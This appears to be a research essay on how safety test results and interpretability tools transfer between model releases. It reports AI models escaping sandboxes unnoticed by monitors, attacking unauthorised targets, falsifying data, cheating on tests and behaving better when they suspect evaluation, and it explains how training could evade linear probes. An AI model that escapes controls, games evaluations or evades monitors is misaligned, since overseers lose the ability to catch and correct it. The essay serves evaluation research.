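An early test may also miss an ability the base model already has. Suppose version k completes a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. A tester who makes ten attempts has an 82% chance of seeing only failures, while one who makes 200 has a 98% chance of seeing at least one success. Later RL could make such rare successes common, as it did in the small-model experiments described earlier. A developer should therefore learn more about the next release from capability tests with many attempts than from tests with few.

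The ability can change even between checkpoints with the same name. In May 2026, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, a month after Anthropic had announced the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer checkpoint completed one simulated cyberattack in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Tech Jack Solutions, a secondary source that marks its figures as only partly verified, gives 3 of 10 on the first simulation for the April version. A rise from 3 to 6 isn't strong evidence on its own, because if the two checkpoints were equally able, a split at least this favourable to the newer one would occur about 18% of the time. The newer checkpoint's success on the second simulation is stronger evidence. The gain may have come from further training or from a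 better way of running the model.

A test may also fail to find an upper limit on one version's abilities that testers could apply to the next. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026 and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. It judged the model unlikely to automate long research projects fully and reliably, but it based this partly on the general trend and on information from Anthropic. In September, METR tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 and found it substantially better than the previous version on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic released the model in November, so this test may not describe the finished version exactly.

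Some abilities weaken the safeguards around a model. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's latest results, describes a test in which researchers had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain them. The monitor had access to the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Because it refused to try in 64% of runs, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions.

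In the same tests, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected. If version k was safe partly because a monitor could catch its misbehaviour, the developer has to test the monitor again on version k+1.

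### What repeated use does to a test

Developers usually train several candidates and release the one that does best. If they choose it using the same safety test whose score they publish, the score overstates how safe the model is.

Suppose a developer has ten candidates, each of which truly fails 5% of the time, and gives each one 200 trials. The standard error of a candidate's score is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) ≈ 0.0154

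or 1.54 percentage points. The lowest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. (That the two numbers match is a coincidence.) The best candidate's expected score is therefore

0.05 − 1.54 × 0.0154 ≈ 0.026

Every candidate fails 5% of the time, but the developer reports a failure rate of about 2.6% (2.8% if calculated exactly, without the normal approximation). If the previous version scored 5% on the same test, the new one seems almost twice as safe even though the true failure rate hasn't changed.

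Real candidates differ, so choosing the best one usually brings some improvement. Say their true failure rates vary around 5% with a standard deviation of one point. The scores then vary by

√(1² + 1.54²) ≈ 1.84 points

and the best of ten will report about 2.2%. But only 1²/1.84², or about 30%, of its apparent advantage is real, so its true rate is about 4.2%. The developer has gained 0.8 points and reports a gain of 2.8.

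The developer can fix this with little effort by testing the chosen candidate again on 200 fresh trials, which gives a score that is right on average. The fresh trials need new questions as well as new answers, since a candidate can also win by happening to do well on the suite's particular questions. New questions matter more when a developer reuses a suite through many releases, because every choice of data, reward and checkpoint may have favoured models that do well on the old ones.

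The choice of prompts can also bias a comparison. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of prompts, independently of each other. If a tester keeps only the prompts the old model failed, the old model will fail on 100% of them and the new model on 10%, though neither is safer. Models with a common base probably fail on many of the same prompts, which would reduce the bias but not remove it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of Astra on jailbreaks that attacking models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. The system card warns that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do badly on these jailbreaks partly for this reason. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned one attacker's patterns. The comparison with its predecessors is still unfair, because the jailbreaks were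 written to defeat earlier models.

Tests can also leak into training data, and mid-training gives them an easy way in. When a developer refreshes a base with newer text, that text may include papers, system cards and online discussions about the tests of the previous version. If the model has learned the expected answers to a fraction L of the questions and never fails on those, a true failure rate f appears as

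(1 − L)f

If a model's true failure rate is 5%, but 40% of the test questions have leaked into its training data and it passes all of those, the measured rate is 3%. Leakage therefore makes a model look safer than it is on a test of refusals, while on a test of dangerous abilities it makes the model look more capable than it is, which errs on the side of caution.

OpenAI measured Astra's hacking ability with ExploitBench, an existing test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. Because the models might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built a second version from flaws found between June and August 2026, on which Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The newer flaws may simply be harder to exploit, so the drop doesn't show how much earlier exposure had raised the scores. But a tester using only the older version would have thought Sol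 nearly as capable as Astra, which scored about seven times as high as Sol on the newer flaws.

OpenAI wrote several of its alignment tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra could not have learned their contents. The next model may not have this protection, because OpenAI has since described the tests publicly and the model's training text may include those descriptions.

### When the model suspects a test

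Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably being tested. If it becomes more common from one version to the next, the same test measures something different in each.

Imagine that a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it suspects nothing and in 2% when it suspects a test. If version k is suspicious in 30% of test cases, its score is

0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.6%

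If version k+1 behaves as version k did in both situations but is suspicious in 80% of test cases, its score falls to 3.6%. Measured misbehaviour would halve, but users would notice no difference because they rarely make the model suspicious.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, in tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports a separate UK government test in which a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment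 evaluation in 96% of cases.

Anthropic also looks for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. An investigator with tools for reading the network's internal activity reviews transcripts of automated safety audits, and a judge scores how far awareness of a test shaped what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports high scores in 32% of transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites 29% as the share of transcripts in which the earlier Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. That figure may use a different definition, so it may not be comparable to the other four.

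These numbers allow a rough bound on what the sandbox result could be hiding. Let a be the share of scenarios in which Mythos 5.2 suspected a test, and suppose it never misbehaved in those. Its failure rate in the remaining scenarios would then be

3.1% / (1 − a)

If Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 43% of the scenarios and behaved well in all of those, it would have misbehaved in 5.4% of the rest, still far below Mythos 5's 39%. If it suspected a test in 96% of them, the figure would be 78%. The 43% and 96% don't come from the sandbox test, so these are illustrations, not estimates. The test result could be very good or nearly worthless, depending on how often the model suspected a test, which Anthropic would have to measure in the same scenarios. Suspicion would account for the whole improvement if Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in about 92% of the scenarios and otherwise behaved just like Mythos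 5. Opus 5.5 provides some reassurance, because it misbehaved in only 3.3% of the scenarios and scored lower than Mythos 5.2 for awareness in the audits.

The bound also assumes that suspicion suppresses misbehaviour, which has to be tested separately. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tests this in one programming environment that tempts models to cheat. (Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).) Adding one line to the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The newer model cheated less even without the line, but adding it doubled the gap between the models from 23 to 46 percentage points. peralice,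 who chose this environment because it had been the most revealing in earlier work, spent a couple of days on the experiment and calls the results very tentative.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make it look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did better in real use. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose raised its success rate substantially if that purpose was correct and lowered it if it was wrong. The largest gaps between tests and real use appeared in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

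This may help to explain peralice's result, because the model could tell from the added line that it was being tested and roughly why. It also means that counting suspicious transcripts isn't enough to correct a score. A model that thinks a task is a harmless puzzle may take risks that it would avoid with real files, while one that guesses the true purpose may be unusually careful. cheema's main criticism of Anthropic is that the company reports how often Mythos 5.2 was aware of being tested but gives little or no estimate of how this changed its behaviour. The developer would need to run the same scenarios with different cues on both the old and new versions.

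### A test built after an incident

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra shows the largest change. It follows what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, in which its earlier models went beyond their assigned task while working on hard hacking problems. For the comparison, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in the ExploitGym test and planted a second, easier route to the answer in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. According to OpenAI's announcement, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The system card gives 55.4% for Sol at maximum reasoning effort and again 0% for Astra, which solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately.

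OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on imitations of this test, although it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks. If so, Astra's restraint carried over to an unfamiliar setting, which is better evidence than a good score on a test it had practised. But the test has only two planted targets. OpenAI also found considerable reasoning about being tested, and much of Astra's was about whether the problem was intentionally impossible. That suspicion could have contributed to its score of zero.

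Astra did less well on a related AISI test, which used simulated hacking problems where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked simulated outside projects or took similar malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour. A perfect score on one test of staying within bounds therefore didn't guarantee a perfect score on another test of the same model, let alone of its successor.

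Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was even more cautious, concluding that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra's reasoning expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at a high effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days for its tests.

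These comparisons don't show how well results carry over between models on a shared base, because neither company has disclosed whether the models share one. OpenAI says that Astra's alignment improvements include changes to the pretraining data, so Astra may well have a new or refreshed base. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, finds no meaningful difference between how the latest Claude system card and earlier ones describe training. An outsider can't tell whether the fall from 39% to 3.1% came from a new base, better post-training, more suspicion or some mixture.

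Successive releases from one company can differ by tens of percentage points on the same test. Mythos 5.2 came out five months after Mythos 5, yet its sandbox result was very different from its predecessor's. That change and Astra's were both improvements, but developers work hardest on the failures that they have measured and that the public has heard about. Other safety results got worse over the same period. OpenAI found that Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol and that its reasoning was harder to monitor, and Anthropic described the safety results of Mythos 5.1 as mixed compared with those of Mythos 5.

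### Where earlier results do help

An old test result is a poor substitute for testing the new version, but it is a useful baseline. A developer can give both versions the same prompts and examine only those on which they behave differently.

Suppose the old version fails on 50 of 1,000 prompts and the new one on 66. If the two sets of prompts were different, the difference of 1.6 points would be only about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Now suppose the prompts were the same, and that both versions fail on 46 of them, the old one alone on 4 and the new one alone on 20. If neither were worse, the 24 prompts on which they differ should split about evenly. The difference between 20 and 4 is

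(20 − 4) / √24 ≈ 3.3

standard errors, which is strong evidence of a regression. A shared base helps here, because related models are more likely to fail on the same prompts, and those failures cancel out.

OpenAI used a matched design to compare Astra with Sol on 54,218 coding tasks taken from its employees' real work. It kept each conversation as it was up to the last turn and had both models write that turn, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor then flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. Even if the two models never failed on the same task, the difference is

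(73 − 34) / √(73 + 34) ≈ 3.8

standard errors, and any overlap would make it larger. Astra voiced suspicion of a test in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol in 2.8%, but leaving out every task in which either did so slightly increased Astra's advantage. The simulation wasn't perfect. When a judge had to pick the real continuation from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart.

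This kind of design works for any two models, but the result is easier to explain when they share a base, because any regression must then come from something that changed in the later training. Suppose the developer changed eight ingredients, such as batches of examples and reward signals, and one of them caused the regression. The developer can restore half of them to their old versions and retrain to see which half contains the cause. Repeating this with the remaining candidates finds the cause in three runs in total. If the base changed too, the cause may not be among the eight.

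Outsiders can make such comparisons using published lineages. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) began with about 2,700 models derived from four small open models. It kept nine from one lineage and five from another, all of which could be compared with the post-trained model from the same family. By design, the selection includes models whose makers had removed their refusals, so it can't show how common such damage is.

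Known failures are also more useful than passes to the next version's testers, because a failure gives them something specific to look for, while a pass doesn't show why the model behaved well. OpenAI tests each new model against jailbreaks from previous rounds of testing, which shows whether old weaknesses have returned. Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" for Mythos 5.1, partly because of disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

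A developer could still give earlier passes some weight. One simple method counts each old trial as a fraction δ of a new one:

effective trials = new trials + δ × old trials

With no failures in n trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so 300 clean trials support a limit of 1%. If version k had 300 clean trials and each is given a weight δ of 0.2 when assessing version k+1, they count as 60 trials, and version k+1 needs another 240 clean trials to support the same limit. If δ is zero, version k+1 needs all 300.

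Developers are in the best position to estimate the right value of δ from data. They know which of their past releases shared a base, and they could check how well each release's test results predicted the next release's, separately for pairs with the same base and pairs with different bases. The value would probably differ between kinds of behaviour. It should also be lower after a long run of RL than after light fine-tuning for style, and close to zero for any test that the new version is much more likely to recognise than the old one was.

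## Whether interpretability findings carry over between versions

The tests described so far measure what a model writes or does, which can change if the model detects signs of a test. Interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity instead. Finding the activity that accompanies deception or a harmful request takes labelled examples and careful checking, so a developer would like to reuse each finding on the next release. Reuse is most likely to work between releases that share a base, because their networks were identical before post-training.

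### What transfer means for each tool

For each token of text, each layer of a network produces a list of several thousand numbers called an activation. Most interpretability tools assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes an activation x and computes

score = w · x + b

A probe's weights and offset are learned from labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. The probe flags anything that scores above a threshold. It transfers if it detects the same thing about as accurately in the new version as in the old one.

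Researchers add a steering vector v, such as the cat vector behind subliminal learning, to the activations while the model is writing:

x′ = x + αv

where α sets the strength. A steering vector transfers if adding it has the same effect on the new version's behaviour. This is a stricter requirement than a probe has to meet, because a network can contain information that its answers don't use.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a whole dictionary of directions without labels. It rebuilds each activation from a small number of them:

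x ≈ c + Σ fⱼdⱼ

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j, fⱼ is how active it is, and c is a constant. Researchers name the features by looking at the text that activates them. An SAE might still reconstruct a new version's activations accurately even though some of its features now represent something else, so researchers need to check its accuracy and its labels separately.

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once to show which features they share. It is specific to those two models, so a developer has to train another for the next release.

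### Old probes on new models

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to the developer's chat version of the same base and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning that base on 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The prompts used to train the probes were hard to classify by vocabulary alone, because the safe ones included questions such as how to kill a Python process.

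Tsatsos measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models, and moving them to the later models changed these by between −0.011 and +0.027. On prompts from other sources, the change was between −0.015 and +0.053.

The probes kept working even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°. The old and new directions were still fairly close, since two unrelated directions would be almost perpendicular. Directions that have nothing to do with safety, such as one for whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by similar amounts.

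A probe's accuracy depends on more than this angle. Roughly, the separation it achieves between two groups is

separation = (distance between the group averages × cos φ) / spread within each group

where φ is the angle between the probe's weights and the line joining the averages. If a 30° rotation were the only change, the probe would keep 87% of its separation. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98%, more than the measured angles predicted in every family. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probe's score. A developer should therefore measure an old probe's accuracy directly and not infer it from the angle.

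There is less evidence about reinforcement learning (RL). Tsatsos left out models trained by RL alone because their activations had barely changed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to the base model's. That suggests an old probe would still work well after such training. But these were small public runs, and a commercial model may receive far more RL.

Direct evidence is also missing on whether probes still work after the base model is refreshed. The closest evidence is in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), which tests probes that predict how well a model will do on benchmarks. One kind of probe, trained at step 200,000 of a model's pretraining, still had an AUC of about 0.75 at the final checkpoint. Another kind fell from 0.67 to 0.56. Some probes can therefore keep working after a great deal of further pretraining, but these were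 not probes for detecting harmful requests.

Interpretability tools are much harder to reuse on a new base model. Tsatsos cites Anthropic's 2024 work on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when they encounter a trigger. Directions that detected this misbehavior worked across sleeper agents with different hidden goals if they shared a base, but not across bases. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) proposes learning a mapping from one model's activations to another's and using it to transfer the tools. But *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) finds that a mapping that aligns two models' activations better doesn't necessarily transfer probes better.

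### SAEs trained on an older version

Early results suggested that SAEs trained on a base model often work on its chat version. Tsatsos reports that in 2024 Kissane and colleagues replaced a layer's activations in a chat model with an SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. In Mistral 7B, an SAE trained on the base model preserved 98.85% of it, and one trained on the chat model preserved 99.01%. But base SAEs worked poorly on the first version of Google's Gemma 2B. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes Google's open SAEs for the next generation of Gemma, reports that base SAEs did almost as well as chat SAEs on the 9B model. It suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses old features, and adds a few new ones that matter less for predicting the next word.

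Those few new features could still matter for safety. A feature that is active only when the model is about to refuse has little effect on average prediction, so an SAE could miss it and still score 98%.

Base features can also change during fine-tuning. *Feature Drift*, by Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, found that they stay relevant but are active in different patterns. According to Tsatsos, base SAEs reconstructed chat activations only 7% to 8% worse in the three model families studied. A feature labeled "dangerous chemistry" in the base model might, for example, also become active on harmless safety warnings in the chat model. The label would then be misleading, even if the SAE were as accurate as before.

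For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the base of GPT-4o, a commercial model, and applied it to post-trained versions of that base. The features they found could control whether a model behaved badly, so base features can causally affect later versions as well as describe them. OpenAI has not said whether the SAE also works on the refreshed base that probably underlies GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

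Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, measured how far RL moves SAE features. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model with RL on mathematics and fitted one SAE to the pooled activations of the starting model and all later checkpoints. Because the directions were fixed, they could follow each feature through training:

drift = average activity at the end − average activity at the start

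The drift was small, gradual and mostly concentrated in about ten features. The largest change was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the output. The features that grew stronger mostly concerned layout, such as the start of a new step or the edges of a formula.

The researchers then added the strengthened features to the starting model as a steering vector. The share of answers that were correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the model trained with RL. But the share that were correct in any format rose only modestly, so steering had mainly improved the formatting. A further 2,000 steps of RL did improve the reasoning, raising the share correct in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%. The researchers also found arithmetic features whose removal hurt the model's accuracy, but adding them to the starting model recovered only a small part of the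 gain from RL.

This evidence suggests that features in the early and middle layers are safer to reuse after RL than those near the output. The study doesn't show whether an SAE trained only on an earlier version would still work on a later one, because its own SAE was trained on every checkpoint. The RL run was also short and limited to mathematics, so it doesn't show what months of RL on many kinds of task would do.

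*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) finds that many supposed reasoning features respond to cue words that are common in reasoning. If a new version of the model reasons with different words, these features may stop activating even though the model reasons as much as before.

### How shifts in a direction relate to behaviour

A direction could also serve as an early warning if its movement during training predicted changes in behaviour. Elcock and colleagues, whose behavioural results appear earlier, tested this on the same small models. They built directions for seven concepts from pairs of contrasting examples, such as a flattering and an honest continuation of the same text, and recorded the activation at the last token before the model answered. For each concept and model, they used the layer at which the two kinds of example were easiest to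 separate in held-out data. They then calculated

separation ratio = distance between the group averages after training / the same distance before

A ratio below 1 means the two groups have moved closer together. SFT on mathematics or code compressed several of the directions, including those for refusal and power-seeking, while RLVR mostly preserved them. A penalty for moving away from the original model reduced the compression slightly. In one model trained on mathematics, the ratio for refusal was 0.87 with the weakest penalty and 0.92 with stronger ones.

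Across the trained checkpoints, these ratios correlated with changes in the corresponding behaviour:

| Concept | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.88 |
| Refusal | +0.81 | +0.54 to +0.92 |
| Self-awareness | +0.81 | +0.60 to +0.93 |
| Sycophancy | −0.78 | −0.91 to −0.49 |
| Stereotyping | +0.69 | +0.38 to +0.88 |
| Accepting correction or shutdown | +0.65 | +0.29 to +0.85 |
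| Coordinating with other AIs | +0.57 | +0.19 to +0.82 |

Based on the squared correlations, the ratio accounts for about 90% of the variation in power-seeking but only a third of the variation in coordination. The intervals are probably too narrow, because checkpoints of the same model aren't independent.

The negative signs make these ratios harder to use as a warning. Elcock and colleagues suggest that a direction may represent the absence of the behaviour, or that the behavioural score may run the opposite way. The first explanation doesn't apply to this measure, because the distance between two averages is the same whichever one is subtracted from the other. A developer would have to learn from earlier releases whether compression is a good or a bad sign for each concept.

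The ratio also leaves out the spread within each group. If the distance fell to 0.87 of its old value and the spread fell by the same proportion, a probe would separate the groups as well as before.

Persona vectors, which researchers introduced in 2025, are similar directions for character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that software can extract one automatically from a description of the trait in ordinary language. The calculation is usually the same kind of subtraction that gives the cat vector. If v is the result, scaled to length 1, the shift in a trait between two versions is

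shift = (average activation of the new version − average activation of the old one) · v

Developers can also use persona vectors to screen training data before using it. They compare the model's activations on a proposed example with those on its own answer, and flag the example if the difference points along the vector for an unwanted trait. According to the textbook, this can catch examples that ordinary content filters miss. A developer who reuses old SFT data can therefore check it without knowing which words to search for.

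The correlations in the table are the best guide here to how well such shifts predict behaviour, since Elcock and colleagues built their directions in much the same way. But finding a correlation after training is easier than forecasting behaviour. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) attempts something closer to a forecast by tracking a model's movement along seven trait directions on 115 neutral prompts during SFT and using it to predict how misaligned the model becomes on a separate test. A developer could repeat this measurement at every checkpoint, because it needs no long conversations or graders.

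### Comparing two versions directly

Model diffing means comparing the internals of two related models to find what training changed. A shared base makes this much easier because the two networks have the same layers and usually the same vocabulary, so a researcher can give both the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other, token by token. This subtraction would be meaningless between separately pretrained networks. Crosscoders can compare models with different architectures, but they first have to learn how the models' internals correspond.

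Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used crosscoders to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder gives each feature one activity fⱼ and two directions, one for each model:

base activation ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + constant

chat activation ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(chat) + constant

Earlier work had found many features that chat training seemed to have added, because their directions had length zero in the base model and a substantial length in the chat model. Minder and colleagues showed that most were artefacts of how the crosscoder was trained.

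To keep the number of active features small, the standard method charges the crosscoder for the length of each direction it uses. This can erase a feature that the base model has only weakly. As a simplified example, suppose a concept has strength a in one of the models. The crosscoder chooses a length n that minimises

(a − n)² + λn

The best choice is n = a − λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. With λ = 0.8, a strength of 1 in the chat model becomes 0.6, while a strength of 0.3 in the base model becomes zero. The concept then looks new in the chat model even though the base model already had it.

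The same penalty can also split a concept in two. One shared feature with a direction of length 1 in each model adds 2 to the penalty, and so do two separate features, one for each model, that are active on the same text. The penalty therefore does not favor the single shared feature, even though it is the accurate description. The researchers found pairs of features with exactly the same direction, one labelled as belonging only to the base model and the other only to the chat model.

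To detect both faults, they measured how well a supposedly new feature could explain the base model's activations. They found the multiple β of the feature that best fits each model and took the ratio

ν = β(base) / β(chat)

which is near 0 for a feature that really is new and near 1 for one that both models have equally. They also changed the training method to one called BatchTopK, which allows only a fixed number of active features and doesn't charge for length. Two duplicate features then use up two places where one would do. Most of the features that this version labelled as new passed the test.

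The new features also affected the chat model's predictions. The researchers added some of them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Near the start of an answer, adding the half that seemed most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, and adding the other half closed 6%. Some of the features responded to harmful requests, and others to false statements by the user or questions about the model's feelings.

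About 40% of the new features were active mainly on the special tokens that mark where one speaker's turn ends and the next begins. Because chat training concentrates so much of its change at these tokens, a probe trained on them in the base model may transfer badly. The method can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new situations. It was tested only on the middle layers of small models, and its features left much of the chat model's behaviour over whole answers unexplained.

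Simple subtraction can reveal a surprising amount when the training was narrow. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues examined 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned to have some peculiarity, such as a false belief about baking or a habit of giving bad medical advice. They ran each model and its predecessor on 10,000 ordinary texts and averaged the differences in activation at each of the first five tokens:

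δ = average of (new activation − old activation)

The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but when the researchers translated δ into words or used it as a steering vector, the results resembled the training data. An AI agent that had this information and could send five prompts to both models identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning 91% of the time. An agent without it did so 39% of the time, even with 50 prompts.

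One of the models had acquired a preference for cats through training on lists of numbers, as in the experiments on subliminal learning. No reader could have found this preference in the training data, but the agent identified it from the activation differences without sending any prompts.

Commercial post-training is a harder case because it mixes many kinds of data. Broad chat training left little or no trace of this sort, and the agents no longer did well when the researchers mixed the narrow data with an equal amount of ordinary web text. But the method still worked when they compared a narrowly trained chat model with the original base, so ordinary chat training doesn't necessarily hide a narrow change that comes after it. A developer who saves a checkpoint after every stage can get a cleaner comparison by subtracting the one saved just before training on the suspicious data.

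### When a direction survives but its role changes

A probe can still detect a concept accurately after the model has stopped acting on it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes on the models' activations distinguished the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers were poor, and post-training made them worse on average.

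Laubrock scored the answers by d′, which is 0 for guessing and negative if a model tends to rank the texts the wrong way round. On summaries of textbook chapters, SFT lowered the score of Apertus, an open 8-billion-weight model, from 0.43 to −0.04. To find where the change had occurred, Laubrock copied activations from the base model into the fine-tuned one halfway through the network. Replacing the activations at the text barely changed the score (−0.11), but replacing those at the question after it raised the score to 0.41. The fine-tuned model still had the information about the text but used it differently when answering.

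Moving a probe from one version to another lowered its d′ by at most 0.15 points on average at the tokens of the text. At the last token, where the answer forms, it lowered d′ by 0.7 to 1.9 points in the upper third of the network. Developers therefore have to choose between a probe on the user's text, which is more likely to keep working after an update, and one near the answer, which is more closely tied to what the model will do.

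Post-training can also improve the connection between a model's internal representations and its answers. In several base models, probes could distinguish true from false statements containing a negation almost perfectly, but the models' answers did not reflect the difference. Post-training largely corrected the answers, although a probe for truth would have scored about the same before and after. By the same reasoning, a probe for harmful requests could remain accurate in a release that had stopped refusing them.

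Refusal may work differently from one release to the next. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three open models to refuse harmful requests by three methods. The method changed how the networks computed a refusal, and training on written reasoning produced a distinct kind of computation in all three models. Architecture affected how reliably a steering vector could control refusals. A developer that changes its method of safety training therefore needs to retest an old steering vector for refusal, even if the base model is the same.

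### When the threshold or the training target moves

After a model update, a probe can rank prompts as well as before and still raise many more false alarms. Suppose harmless prompts score 0 on average and harmful ones 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the alarm goes off above 1.5. It catches 69% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 7% of harmless ones. If an update adds 1 to every score, the alarm catches 93% and wrongly flags 31%. A developer who checks only the AUC won't notice the change, because AUC measures ranking and stays at 0.92.

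In the base models Tsatsos tested, probes for unsafe prompts, set to their default thresholds, flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded dangerous. In the reasoning models built on those base models, they flagged 38% to 68%. Thresholds also failed to carry over between sets of prompts. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in the original set caught only 19% to 34% in another.

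Part of the reason is that the probes were responding to how dangerous a prompt sounded. Their AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a text-only classifier on the original prompts, and 0.03 to 0.20 higher on the other set. A probe that mostly detects alarming words may transfer very well to the next version, since both versions receive the same words.

Training a model to lower a probe's score would cause a different kind of failure. The smallest change in activation that lowers the score by s has length s/‖w‖ and lies along the probe's weights w, leaving the directions orthogonal to w unchanged. If the bad behaviour also depends on those directions, the model can lower the score and keep the behaviour, much as a model can learn to leave a plan out of its chain of thought. This follows from the mathematics of a linear probe, but how quickly it would happen in a commercial training run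 is conjecture.

Milder uses of a probe could have a similar effect over several releases. A developer who repeatedly chooses the candidate with the lowest deception score, or removes training examples that a persona vector flags, favours models whose faults the tool can't detect. Keeping a second probe out of training and selection would help, unless both probes use nearly the same direction.

### Whether neurons could be fixed reference points

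SAE features have no natural numbering, so feature 500 in one SAE is unrelated to feature 500 in another. Neurons, however, keep their positions when a developer trains an existing network further. If each neuron had a clear function, a researcher could write down what neuron 500 in layer 12 does and check whether it still does that in every release built on the same base model, without training a new SAE.

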